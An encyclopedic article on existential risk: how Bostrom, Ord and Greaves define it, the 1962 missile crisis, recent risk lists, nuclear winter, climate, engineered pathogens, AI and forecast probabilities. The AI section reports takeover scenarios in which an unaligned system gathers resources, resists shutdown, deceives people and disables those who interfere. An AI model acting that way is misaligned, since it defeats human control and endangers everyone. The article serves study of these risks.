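# Existential risks and the claim that humanity's moral development must keep pace with its technology

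## What makes a risk existential, and what is said to be lagging

An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Asteroids have always posed such a risk, but people began creating their own with the atomic bomb. Some scientists, philosophers and public figures, including Bertrand Russell, Carl Sagan and the AI executive Dario Amodei, have concluded that humanity can now destroy itself and may lack the judgement to avoid doing so.

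The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord presents one of the best-known recent versions of the claim in *The Precipice* (2020). He argues that technology has given humanity power over its whole future while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". He thinks the gap is widening, and that over the next few centuries humanity will either act decisively to protect itself or, in all likelihood, lose everything it might have become. To judge whether he is right, readers need to know what would count as such a loss and what kind of wisdom he thinks humanity lacks.

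### Two definitions

Nick Bostrom, also then at Oxford, had defined the term eighteen years earlier in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted dangers by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which may be one person, a local population, or all of humankind and its successors. A harm's intensity is endurable if people can recover from it or find ways of coping, and terminal if it kills them or permanently cripples their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. Among personal harms, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. Among local harms, a recession is endurable and a genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Bostrom calls a risk existential if it is both global and terminal, meaning that its bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail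 its potential".

Ord more briefly defines an existential risk as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential catastrophe as the destruction itself. Although his definition mentions only humanity, he leaves room for the value of the environment, other animals and whatever succeeds *Homo sapiens*, as Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* notes. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves compares Ord's wording with a later version of Bostrom's and judges the two "essentially equivalent". She says Ord leaves out extinction only because an extinct species has lost its potential anyway.

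Ord's definition differs from the one in Bostrom's 2002 paper in what "potential" means. Bostrom had a specific goal in mind, which he called posthumanity, a stage at which technology has taken people far beyond present human capacities. He therefore counted a permanent halt in technology as an existential disaster even if human life went on. Ord's definition names no such goal. If a peaceful, prosperous world stayed at today's level of technology until the Earth became uninhabitable, Bostrom's 2002 definition would count that as an existential disaster, while under Ord's it would depend on how much that world had missed.

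Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to defining existential risk by lost value. They say that doing so builds in a utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist ethics. Roughly, this means that what matters is the total amount of good, that people should use technology to outgrow their biology, and that the far future has a very strong claim on the present. They point out that most people do not hold these values, which is a problem for researchers who speak on behalf of humanity as a whole. The objection is strongest against counting a halt in technology as an existential catastrophe, since only someone who already wanted a posthuman future would see it as one. It has less force against a permanent tyranny, which people of very different moral outlooks would condemn. Even the badness of extinction is open to some dispute. Greaves notes that philosophers who tie the badness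 of an event to its effects on particular people may struggle to explain why it would be bad for later generations never to exist.

Both definitions concern risk, which depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because nobody could rule out ignition then.

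### Extinction, collapse, tyranny and catastrophe

Ord divides existential catastrophes into those that permanently leave the world without humans, without civilisation, or with a civilisation that survives in a terrible form, "with little or no value".

Greaves finds several problems with the obvious definition of extinction. Physics guarantees that humanity will die out eventually, so only an early end can be the catastrophe. If people evolved into a different species, or moved to other planets and lived equally well there, nothing important would necessarily be lost. She settles on the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

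Unrecoverable collapse is harder to recognise because it depends on what happens over the following centuries. The collapse has to be global, as *Existential catastrophe*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes, and it has to last. Greaves gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a much smaller population at subsistence level, after which advanced technology never returns. Bostrom suggests it might not return because earlier generations have already used up much of the coal, oil and ore that a primitive society could reach. But survivors with good records of how things once worked would have a head start over their ancestors.

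A global catastrophe, by contrast, is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible. Thresholds for the term vary widely. According to *Extinction of the human species*, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses the death of 10% of the world's population. That is now more than 800 million people, about 80 times Bostrom and Ćirković's figure.

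Researchers often study existential and global catastrophic risks together, and *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies* describes them as "a unified class of problems". Other writers use "existential risk" more narrowly. E-International Relations (2022) quoted Ord's definition, then explained it as a risk that can credibly lead to human extinction. This narrower sense is the more common one in the literature, according to *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Readers who see a figure for "existential risk" therefore need to check whether it includes collapse and tyranny or only extinction.

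### Two test cases

Suppose a war kills a tenth of humanity, more people than any war in history, and the survivors rebuild within a century. Under either definition, this is a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Bostrom says the same of a world war fought with conventional weapons and of a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from both, though they would be extremely horrible.

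Whether a catastrophe is existential depends on whether humanity can recover from it, not on the death toll alone. Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* recalls an example from the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by Derek Parfit, who supervised Ord's doctorate. Parfit imagined a war that kills 99% of people. He held that the step from 99% to 100% is a far greater loss than the step from peace to 99%, because the last 1% might rebuild and their descendants might live for a very long time. If they do rebuild, the war is not an existential catastrophe, any more than the war that killed a tenth was.

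*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom's scheme for placing mass violence on a planetary scale in a lesser category, and for making genocide less than existential by definition because it strikes only one people. Bostrom had written that calling a disaster endurable does not mean calling it acceptable, and that it may well be terminal for the people persecuted in it. That answers part of the criticism, but he also used the category to set priorities. Maxipok, his rule of thumb for people acting on behalf of humanity, is to maximise the probability of an "okay" outcome, which he defined as any outcome that avoids existential disaster. By that definition, the war that kills 800 million people is okay. He offered the rule as a suggestion and granted that other moral aims exist, which softens this result but does not remove it.

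The war was also what Ord calls a risk factor, a condition that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, or weakens humanity's ability to respond to one, even if it would not be such a catastrophe itself. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) explains the term with the usual example of a war between great powers, which could push the combatants to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to fund research into worse ones. Humanity survived the war in the test case, but an outcome with no recovery was more likely during the fighting than before it.

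Bostrom and Ord both class a world dictatorship that nobody can overthrow as an existential catastrophe, even if it kills nobody, because it closes off nearly everything that humanity might have done. People and their descendants live out their natural lives under it in misery or close to it. It differs from the ten-year Reich in how long it lasts, and on the day of the takeover the two could look exactly alike. Greaves imagines a regime that advanced technology has made permanent. Only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else still hopes for a successful revolt. In her view, the catastrophe happened at the takeover, whether or not anybody ever finds out.

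She also uses dictatorship to show that "potential" needs care. Suppose the regime has one weakness, which gives its opponents a 1% chance of ever bringing it down. If humanity's potential means the best future still possible, the takeover has not touched it, since the free future remains possible. That cannot be right. Greaves prefers to work with expected value, the average worth of all the possible futures with each weighted by its probability. Leaving her refinements aside, an event is an existential catastrophe if

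(expected value before − expected value after) > α × (expected value before − value if humanity died out at once)

where α is some large fraction. She thinks 90% would do, and that 50% would also be reasonable.

Suppose, for illustration, that the free future is worth 100, life under the regime 5, and immediate extinction 0. Before the takeover, humanity could expect 100. Afterwards it can expect 1% of 100 plus 99% of 5, which is 5.95. The loss is about 94, so the takeover counts as existential at either setting of α. If the regime is milder and life under it is worth 40, the loss falls to about 59, which meets the 50% threshold but not the 90% one. Permanence alone therefore does not make a world government an existential catastrophe. Bostrom suggests that a single decision-making body at the top, which might be a democratic world government, could be the only protection against some of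 the slower ways of losing what people value. Whether a permanent world government would be a catastrophe depends on how bad life under it would be compared with what it rules out, and people with different ideals will disagree about that.

### Three things called wisdom

In an interview for Oxford Alumni's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, Ord said that humanity has the power to end its own story but lacks the wisdom to make sure that it doesn't. In the book, he writes more specifically that humanity lacks "maturity, coordination and foresight". These are different deficiencies, but the debate tends to describe them all as a lack of wisdom.

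Wisdom can mean having the knowledge and foresight to understand what a weapon or an experiment can do and what is likely to follow from it. Bostrom explains that existential risks make this especially hard. People learned to handle fires, epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error, but they cannot learn to handle existential risks that way, because an existential catastrophe happens only once and leaves nobody in a position to apply the lesson.

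Moral development can also refer to moral motives, meaning whether people care enough about strangers, foreigners and later generations to hold back even against their own interests. More knowledge does not supply these motives, since a government may fully understand that a weapon endangers the whole world and still build it for the advantage it brings.

It can also mean the institutions through which people act together, such as laws, treaties, agencies and chains of command. Bostrom calls the reduction of existential risk a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute, so each country has a reason to let others provide it. He also doubts that a well-informed and well-meaning majority of countries could protect itself by banning a dangerous technology if a few less scrupulous ones kept developing it.

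A society can have motive, knowledge or control without having the others. In Ord's account of the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had the motive but lacked knowledge and control. Both went to great lengths to avoid war and resisted the hawks around them. But American leaders assumed that a conventional attack on Cuba would meet a conventional response, unaware that the Soviet Union had 158 nuclear warheads on the island, more than 90 of them for tactical use against an invasion fleet. Khrushchev could not hold his own forces back, and a Soviet general shot down an American spy plane against Khrushchev's explicit orders.

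Fidel Castro lacked restraint. He asked Khrushchev to fire the nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded, even though he knew this would annihilate Cuba. There was also no dependable chain of command to contain him, because Khrushchev had even less control over the Cuban forces than over the Soviet ones.

Little besides a procedure guarded the nuclear torpedo on the Soviet submarine B-59. To fire it, the captain needed the agreement of the political officer, who held the other half of the firing key. On 27 October the boat was out of radio contact, an American warship was dropping depth charges around it, and nobody on board knew whether war had begun. The captain, in a rage, told the crew to prepare the torpedo, and the political officer agreed. The captain might not have gone through with it, but on any of the other three submarines in the group, the two men's agreement would have been enough.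 B-59 happened to be carrying the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, whose consent the captain also needed, and Arkhipov refused.

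## Which dangers are named, and whether each could end humanity

Most public lists of dangers to humanity still include nuclear war, which Arkhipov's refusal may have averted in 1962. Climate change, AI and engineered diseases have joined it. The people who compile these lists choose their entries in different ways, and many do not ask whether a danger could kill everybody or only a great many people.

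### Four recent lists

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) is the latest statement to accompany the Doomsday Clock, which the magazine created in 1947 to show how close the world was to catastrophe. Midnight represents the apocalypse. Each year a board of specialists in nuclear risk, climate change and new technologies sets the hands, after consulting a second board that includes eight Nobel laureates. In January 2026 they moved the Clock from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest it has ever been. The board sets the Clock by judgement, and a second on it does not represent a set amount of probability.

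The board blamed the change mainly on the United States, Russia and China, which it thought had become more aggressive and less willing to cooperate. It named nuclear weapons, climate change, AI and several biological dangers, including state weapons programmes and the decline of public health agencies in the United States. It also called the spread of autocracy a "threat accelerant" but "not in itself an existential threat". Ord would call such an accelerant a risk factor.

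The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health took a more quantitative approach, sorting hundreds of possible threats into a pyramid with four levels. The medical journal *The Lancet* announced the commission in 2022, and the commission presented its findings in Berlin on 11 October 2026. It had 35 members according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*, and 37 according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué el uso malintencionado de la IA podría causar la extinción*. The top level contains only nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, which the commission describes as "threats with the potential to lead to human extinction by 2100", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100*. The 15 "major catastrophic threats" below it include climate change, natural pandemics, conventional war,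 air pollution, obesity and low educational attainment.

The commission's list of threats grew a good deal over time. When IHME (2022), the health-statistics institute at the University of Washington, announced the commission, it named threats including pandemics, climate change, conflict and high body mass index, but not AI.

For each threat, the commission modelled a plausible better future and a plausible worse one, and compared people's health in the two. Its unit was the disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost to early death, illness or disability. As the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains, the figure for each threat is

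avoidable loss = DALYs in the worse future − DALYs in the better future

added up from 2025 to 2100. HealthStat.gr's *Αυτές είναι οι μεγαλύτερες απειλές για τη Δημόσια Υγεία* (2026) lists three conditions for calling a threat catastrophic: it could cost at least a billion DALYs, there is enough data to model it, and policy could make a real difference. These conditions favour familiar problems over new ones. The commission has decades of records on obesity, but as CNN notes, its figures for AI are theoretical, because no malicious use of AI has yet caused harm on a global scale.

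Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) gives avoidable losses of 16.1 billion DALYs for low educational attainment, 13.8 billion for income inequality, 10.4 billion for malicious AI and 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict. According to Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026), the commission asked readers not to treat the figures as a ranking, which would place poor schooling above nuclear war. One good reason to follow that advice is that the totals for nuclear conflict and AI allow for the likelihood that neither disaster will happen. The commission estimates that preventive measures could avert about 133 million deaths from nuclear conflict, but a war could kill far more people than that. In an invented example, a one-in-fifty chance of a war that kills 5 billion people would count as 100 million deaths. The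 totals also leave out everyone who would never be born after an extinction, a loss Parfit thought much greater than the rest.

António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, gave a much shorter list of existential threats in September 2026: AI, climate change and inequality. He did not include nuclear war.

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) covers five dangers, with a specialist writing about each: climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and asteroids. The foundation, a Swedish charity, released it in December 2025, according to the Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025). Because the foundation's report deals with global catastrophes, it does not have to show that any of the five could end humanity. Its entry on AI concerns armed forces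 relying on AI to choose targets or advise commanders, and it has no separate entry on AI systems escaping human control.

That broader fear had reached the public in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement didn't specify how AI might cause extinction, which helped people with quite different worries agree on it.

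| Danger | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | Lancet Commission | Guterres | Global Challenges Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Yes | Yes, with extinction potential | No | Yes |
| Climate change | Yes | Yes, as catastrophic | Yes | Yes |
| AI | Yes | Yes, with extinction potential | Yes | Military decisions only |
| Engineered pathogens | Yes | Only as a use of AI | No | As biological weapons |
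| Ecological collapse | No | No | No | Yes |
| Asteroids | No | No | No | Yes |
| Inequality | No | Yes, as catastrophic | Yes | No |

Some of these lists use "existential" more loosely than Bostrom and Ord do. Inequality shortens many lives and may make countries less able to cooperate, but nobody has described a convincing way for it to cause extinction by itself, so it is closer to a risk factor. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls nuclear war, climate change, the misuse of biotechnology and AI "existential risks" without separating out the disasters humanity could recover from. In the Global Challenges Foundation report, the marine scientist David Obura writes that ecological collapse has "greater existential importance" than short-term economic concerns, which roughly means that it matters more to human survival. Such phrases are reasonable in a public warning, but readers should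 not take them as claims about extinction.

*Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time.

### Nuclear war

The Global Challenges Foundation estimates that the world has 12,241 nuclear weapons, with Russia and the United States holding more than 90% of them. Even if they all exploded, the blasts and fallout would probably not kill everyone, because people are too widely scattered. The case for extinction therefore depends on the later effects on the weather, which scientists call nuclear winter.

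A nuclear explosion over a city ignites buildings, fuel and plastics across a wide area, and the fires give off black soot. If the fires burn fiercely enough, the hot air carries the soot up through the lower atmosphere. Sunlight then warms the soot and lifts it further, into the stratosphere, where no rain washes it out. It can stay there for years and spread around the globe. Less sunlight reaches the ground, so temperatures and rainfall drop and growing seasons shorten. Harvests fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

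*Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) simulated this sequence with models of the climate, crops and fisheries. In the smallest simulated war, India and Pakistan used 100 weapons, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, which put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The attacks killed 27 million people directly, and about 255 million more had no food by the end of the second year. In a larger war between the same two countries, with 47 million tonnes of soot, the famine killed about 2.5 billion. A war between the United States and Russia produced 150 million tonnes of soot, which cut the world's production of calories from crops by about 90% within a few years, and more than 5 billion people starved.

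These figures assume that countries stop trading food, and that those with too little give a minimum ration to as many people as possible and nothing to the rest. Real governments might do better by keeping trade going or finding new foods, or worse by fighting over what was left. Even in the model's worst case, well over a billion people survive, and countries such as Australia and New Zealand can still grow enough food for their own populations. This would be perhaps the greatest catastrophe in history, but it would lead to extinction only if something else killed the survivors or prevented them from ever having enough children to sustain the population.

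Researchers also disagree about the amount of soot. *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Reisner and colleagues, 2018), a study from the Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, simulated a war with 100 small weapons, modelling the fire in detail instead of assuming how much soot would rise from it. It found that most of the soot stayed too low to have much effect on the climate. Robock and other nuclear-winter researchers replied that the Los Alamos team had chosen an area with too little to burn and had stopped the simulation before the fire could develop fully. Much of the disagreement is about how much fuel a modern city contains and whether it would burn as a firestorm, a single great fire that sucks in air from all sides. Hamburg and Hiroshima had firestorms in the Second World War, but many other cities that burned did not.

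The US National Academies reviewed the whole sequence in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). They found large gaps in what scientists know about how cities would burn, how much smoke would rise and what the cooling would do to ecosystems and economies. They called for better data and for different research teams to run their models on the same scenarios. These gaps are a reason to distrust any exact death toll, but soot from a large enough war could still cause a famine even if Xia and colleagues have overestimated the amount of soot severalfold.

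The Lancet Commission was confident enough of the danger to place nuclear conflict in its top category. Common Dreams quotes its warning that famine "would affect all regions of the world, including those far from the conflict itself". The commission also counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. That record is evidence about whether a war might begin, but not about whether the survivors would recover, which is where the commission's case for extinction is weakest. An unrecoverable collapse is easier to imagine than extinction, though there is no evidence from experience for either.

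### Climate change

Climate change appears on all four lists, but the Lancet Commission does not say it could cause human extinction. The commission estimates that holding warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C would save 1.89 billion years of healthy life by 2100. Europa Press notes that the estimate covers only the direct harms that researchers can now measure, such as extreme heat and air pollution. It leaves out drought and displacement, which may be among the most dangerous effects.

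Heat can kill even without famine or war. People cool themselves by sweating, which stops working when the air is both hot and humid enough. Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, set the limit at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, measured with a thermometer wrapped in damp cloth to combine heat with humidity. Past that point, even a healthy person resting in the shade would eventually overheat. They calculated that some regions would begin to cross the limit with about 7°C of global warming, and most of the places where people now live would cross it with 11 or 12°C. Vecellio and colleagues (2022) later tested young, healthy adults in a heated chamber and found that their bodies began to lose control of their temperature at a wet-bulb temperature of around 31°C in humid air, so danger would arrive sooner than Sherwood and Huber thought.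 Still, in 2024 the world was about 1.55°C warmer than before industrialisation. At 4.4°C, large areas could have periods of lethal heat, but cooler regions would remain habitable.

Food loss would have wider effects. Heat and drought reduce harvests, and crops could fail in several major farming regions in the same year. People would leave places that could no longer support them. The Global Challenges Foundation warns that warming beyond 3°C could bring conditions the planet has not had for millions of years. It also describes tipping points, thresholds past which an ice sheet or a rainforest changes abruptly and may not change back. One such change can trigger others by releasing more carbon or altering rainfall elsewhere.

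*Climate Endgame* (2022), by Kemp, Xu and colleagues, argues that researchers have paid too little attention to where climate change could lead. Luke Kemp also worked with Cremer on the criticism of the standard definition of existential risk. The paper calls on scientists to study warming of 3°C and above, and how famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease could combine. On one of its projections, about 2 billion people will live in areas with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million today, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. The paper does not claim that climate change will probably cause extinction, but it argues that nobody has done the work needed to rule it out, and that sensible planning has to consider bad outcomes even when they are unlikely.

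Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) answered in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They agreed that catastrophic risks deserve study but denied that scientists had neglected extreme warming. In their view, researchers had already relied too heavily on a scenario with implausibly high emissions from coal. Ord could not find a convincing way for warming to end civilisation by itself, although he did not rule one out. He also treated warming as a source of stress that could make other disasters more likely.

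The two camps are closer than they seem. Both think that a much hotter world would be more prone to war, and that a war could end humanity, which the heat alone could not. Kemp and colleagues count such a war as part of the danger from climate change, while those who call climate a risk factor count it under nuclear weapons. The choice affects which danger ranks highest but not how many people would die, and cutting emissions would help in either case.

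### Engineered pathogens

A natural disease is unlikely to kill everyone, partly because few diseases are both very deadly and very contagious. Rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms but rarely passes between people, while measles spreads very easily but kills only a small share of those who catch it. The fear is that someone could build a pathogen that is as deadly as rabies, as contagious as measles, and able to spread for a long time before the people carrying it feel ill.

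The simplest mathematical model of an epidemic shows how hard it would be for such a pathogen to reach everyone. Let R₀ be the number of people that each infected person infects at the start, when nobody is immune. If everyone mixes freely and does nothing to avoid the disease, the share of people who never catch it, s, satisfies

s = e^(−R₀ × (1 − s))

If R₀ is 3, about 6% of people would escape infection, or nearly 500 million out of 8 billion. If R₀ is 15, roughly that of measles, only about 2,400 people would escape. At that point, the number of survivors depends mostly on how lethal the pathogen is. If it killed 99.9% of the people it infected, about 8 million would survive. A disease would have to be both extremely contagious and extremely lethal to bring the number of survivors close to zero.

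The model also overestimates the pathogen's spread, because people do not mix freely. Some live on islands, in remote settlements or at polar research stations, and people change their behaviour when a plague arrives. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, American Samoa turned ships away and recorded no deaths from the disease. Neighbouring Western Samoa let a ship from Auckland land its passengers and lost about a fifth of its population.

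*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, identifies isolated communities as the main obstacle to wiping out humanity with a disease. RAND's researchers thought AI might be able to help create a disease with a death rate close to 100%, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, but the attacker would then have to infect the communities that had isolated themselves. The last step would be to find and exterminate the survivors, according to The Sociable's *RAND Wargames To See If AI Could Wipe Out Humanity*. A terrorist group could hardly do that, because most of its members would already be dead.

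Isolation would be less useful against an organism that could spread without people. A fungus that attacks amphibians has probably wiped out dozens of species since the 1970s, partly because it can live on hardier animals while the vulnerable ones die. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is worried about a more extreme threat, called mirror life. The molecules in living things have a consistent handedness, like gloves that all fit the same hand. A laboratory might one day build bacteria from mirror images of these molecules. The predators and immune defences that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail to recognise them, so the mirror bacteria could spread through soil and water and kill people, animals and crops. Wind might carry them even to an island that refused all visitors, and its inhabitants would then lose their food too.

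Nobody has made a mirror cell, and the scientists from nine countries who warned about them in December 2024 wanted to prevent anyone from doing so. The danger is therefore predicted from organisms that do not exist, and it depends on whether people decide to create them. But the scientists described a biological threat that would reach even isolated villages, which an ordinary pandemic probably would not.

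The Lancet Commission places natural pandemics in its lower group of dangers and AI-designed bioweapons in its top group. It has no separate entry for a pathogen that a government engineered without AI, even though such a pathogen would be just as deadly.

### Artificial intelligence

The commission also gives its AI entry a misleading name, "malicious use", because the entry includes a danger that doesn't require anyone to be malicious. Common Dreams lists several examples from the commission's analysis, including bioweapons, autonomous nuclear weapons and ransomware attacks on hospitals and banks. But the last item on the commission's list is "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, acts by itself and pursues aims that people did not intend.

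Misuse of AI would cause extinction through some other weapon. AI might help a small group design a pathogen that once required a team of specialists, or carry out attacks faster than anyone could respond. The group would still have to make and use the weapon, and the limits on how much harm nuclear war and pandemics can do would still apply, though AI might get around some of them. Its main effect would be to let more people attempt such an attack.

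People could also lose control of an AI system. A company might train one to achieve goals over long periods with little supervision, and the goals it learns might differ slightly from the intended ones. The system may then try to acquire money, computing power and freedom from being switched off, because these are useful for almost any goal. Disabling people who threaten to interfere would also be useful. The commission thinks such a system would be especially dangerous if it gained access to financial networks, infrastructure or machines that act in the physical world. CNN reports that Anthropic, the AI company Amodei runs, acknowledged in September 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, that its models could pose a "catastrophic or existential risk to humanity".

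At RAND, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that AI could not kill everyone, then tried to disprove it by looking for a method that would work. They considered nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet. According to The Sociable, they found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints" and cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Pathogens seemed more likely to succeed, though isolated survivors would be a problem for an attacker. The researchers could not rule out heating either. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them might make the Earth uninhabitable, but someone would first have to manufacture and release that amount without being stopped.

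The researchers concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while it prepared, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintained it had died. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, thinks extinction is very unlikely for that reason, but he also warns, according to ConsumerAffairs, that developers are building some of these capabilities without meaning to.

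The requirement that AI must aim at extinction is open to question, because in the commission's account of lost control, a system might adopt that aim as a step towards another goal, without anyone having chosen it. The requirement that AI must be able to survive without people is easier to defend. Computers need electricity, spare parts and repairs, so a system that killed everybody today would soon stop working. But a capable system might wait until robots could do that work, so Vermeer's argument holds better for 2025 than for the long term.

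RAND also examined whether AI could kill everyone, which is more than an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense requires. An AI system that took permanent control of governments and armies could leave people on remote islands alone and still cause such a catastrophe by ruling everyone else, like the permanent dictatorship that Greaves imagined.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could bring about such an outcome. She calls the takeover just described "decisive" because it happens abruptly and through a very powerful system. An "accumulative" catastrophe builds up from harms that each seem manageable on their own, as AI spreads false information, makes surveillance cheap, disrupts jobs and opens new weaknesses in computer networks. People gradually trust one another less, and institutions lose their ability to cope. Then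 a shock that a healthy society would have survived, such as a large cyberattack, causes an irreversible collapse.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a quieter process that need not end in a sudden collapse. Governments have to give some weight to citizens' interests because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need them as employees and customers. If AI takes over enough of this work, governments and companies have less reason to consider people's interests. Competition pushes each organisation to hand more decisions to machines, and people may end up with no practical way to take them back.

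Both arguments fit a pattern that is already visible, in which organisations adopt AI because their rivals do. Their case that the result would be permanent is weaker. A slow decline gives voters, courts and regulators many chances to notice and change course, while a sudden takeover may give them none. But people might see the decline and still fail to act if each country or company expected to lose by slowing down alone. Neither paper can specify how much erosion would be too much, and until someone can, the accumulative route will remain harder to test than RAND's scenarios.

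### How the dangers combine

Several of these dangers would not cause extinction on their own, usually because they would not reach the last survivors or last long enough, but they might if combined with a second danger. Researchers worry in particular about AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, and about climate change raising tensions between countries that have them.

RAND considered three ways AI could lead to nuclear use: a government could deliberately give it a part in the decision, it could deceive leaders with false messages or manipulated sensor data, or it could break into the control systems through computer networks if safeguards were weak enough. The United States, Russia and China are all bringing AI into their armed forces, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wants them to agree on guidelines, above all for nuclear command. AI appeals to militaries partly because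 it can sort through warnings faster than staff officers can. That speed may also leave people less time to question its output, and on the submarine B-59, avoiding nuclear use depended on one officer's refusal to go along with the others.

Wilfred Wan, who directs research on weapons of mass destruction at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, thinks experts have focused too narrowly on nuclear command. In his chapter of the Global Challenges Foundation report, he is more concerned that new technology mixes conventional and nuclear war. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones, probably trained with AI, damaged more than 40 Russian strategic bombers, which are part of Russia's nuclear forces. The attack did not require AI in a nuclear launch system, but Wan argues that Russia's response could have been far more dangerous if Moscow had believed Western governments were trying to disarm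 it.

Climate stress could start a crisis. Chi Xu, who co-wrote *Climate Endgame*, pointed out that the extreme heat his team projects for 2070 would affect two nuclear powers and seven laboratories that keep the most dangerous pathogens. India and Pakistan already quarrel over water. Both depend on the Indus and its tributaries, which get some of their water from glaciers. In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, India suspended the treaty that divides these rivers.

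The two countries began fighting the following month, using drones and missiles against each other for the first time. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026) says that nuclear brinkmanship and disinformation accompanied the attacks. A ceasefire came after 88 hours. Terrorism caused the conflict, and there is no good evidence that climate change did. But hotter summers and less reliable rivers would give the two governments more to fight about. If one of their wars became nuclear, the soot could cause famine in uninvolved countries.

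## How likely the dangers are thought to be

Some forecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 1%, while Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. They disagree about the future, but their figures also differ because Ord's includes unrecoverable collapse and permanent tyranny as well as extinction.

### The main estimates

Ord published his estimates in 2020 and meant them to show the rough size of each risk. He put the risk from AI that people fail to control at 1 in 10, which is more than half of his total. He gave engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each. He put all natural dangers together, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, at 1 in 10,000. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that, in his figure for AI, Ord already assumed that people would make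 a serious effort to prevent a catastrophe.

Ord has since come to think that the risk from nuclear war has risen and the risk from climate change has fallen, according to the New York Times reporters Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity* (2026). For pandemics and AI, he sees many changes but no clear overall direction.

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It put the same questions to 80 experts and to 89 superforecasters, who had a proven record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The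 median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

The table compares these forecasts with Ord's and with three sets of answers from 2023 about AI. In the tournament rows, the experts' figure for each danger comes from specialists in that danger.

| Respondents | Outcome | Time span | Any cause | AI | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 17% | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
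| Tournament experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | By 2100 | 20% | 12% | 8% | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | By 2100 | 9% | 2.13% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 6% | 3% | 0.55% | 1% |
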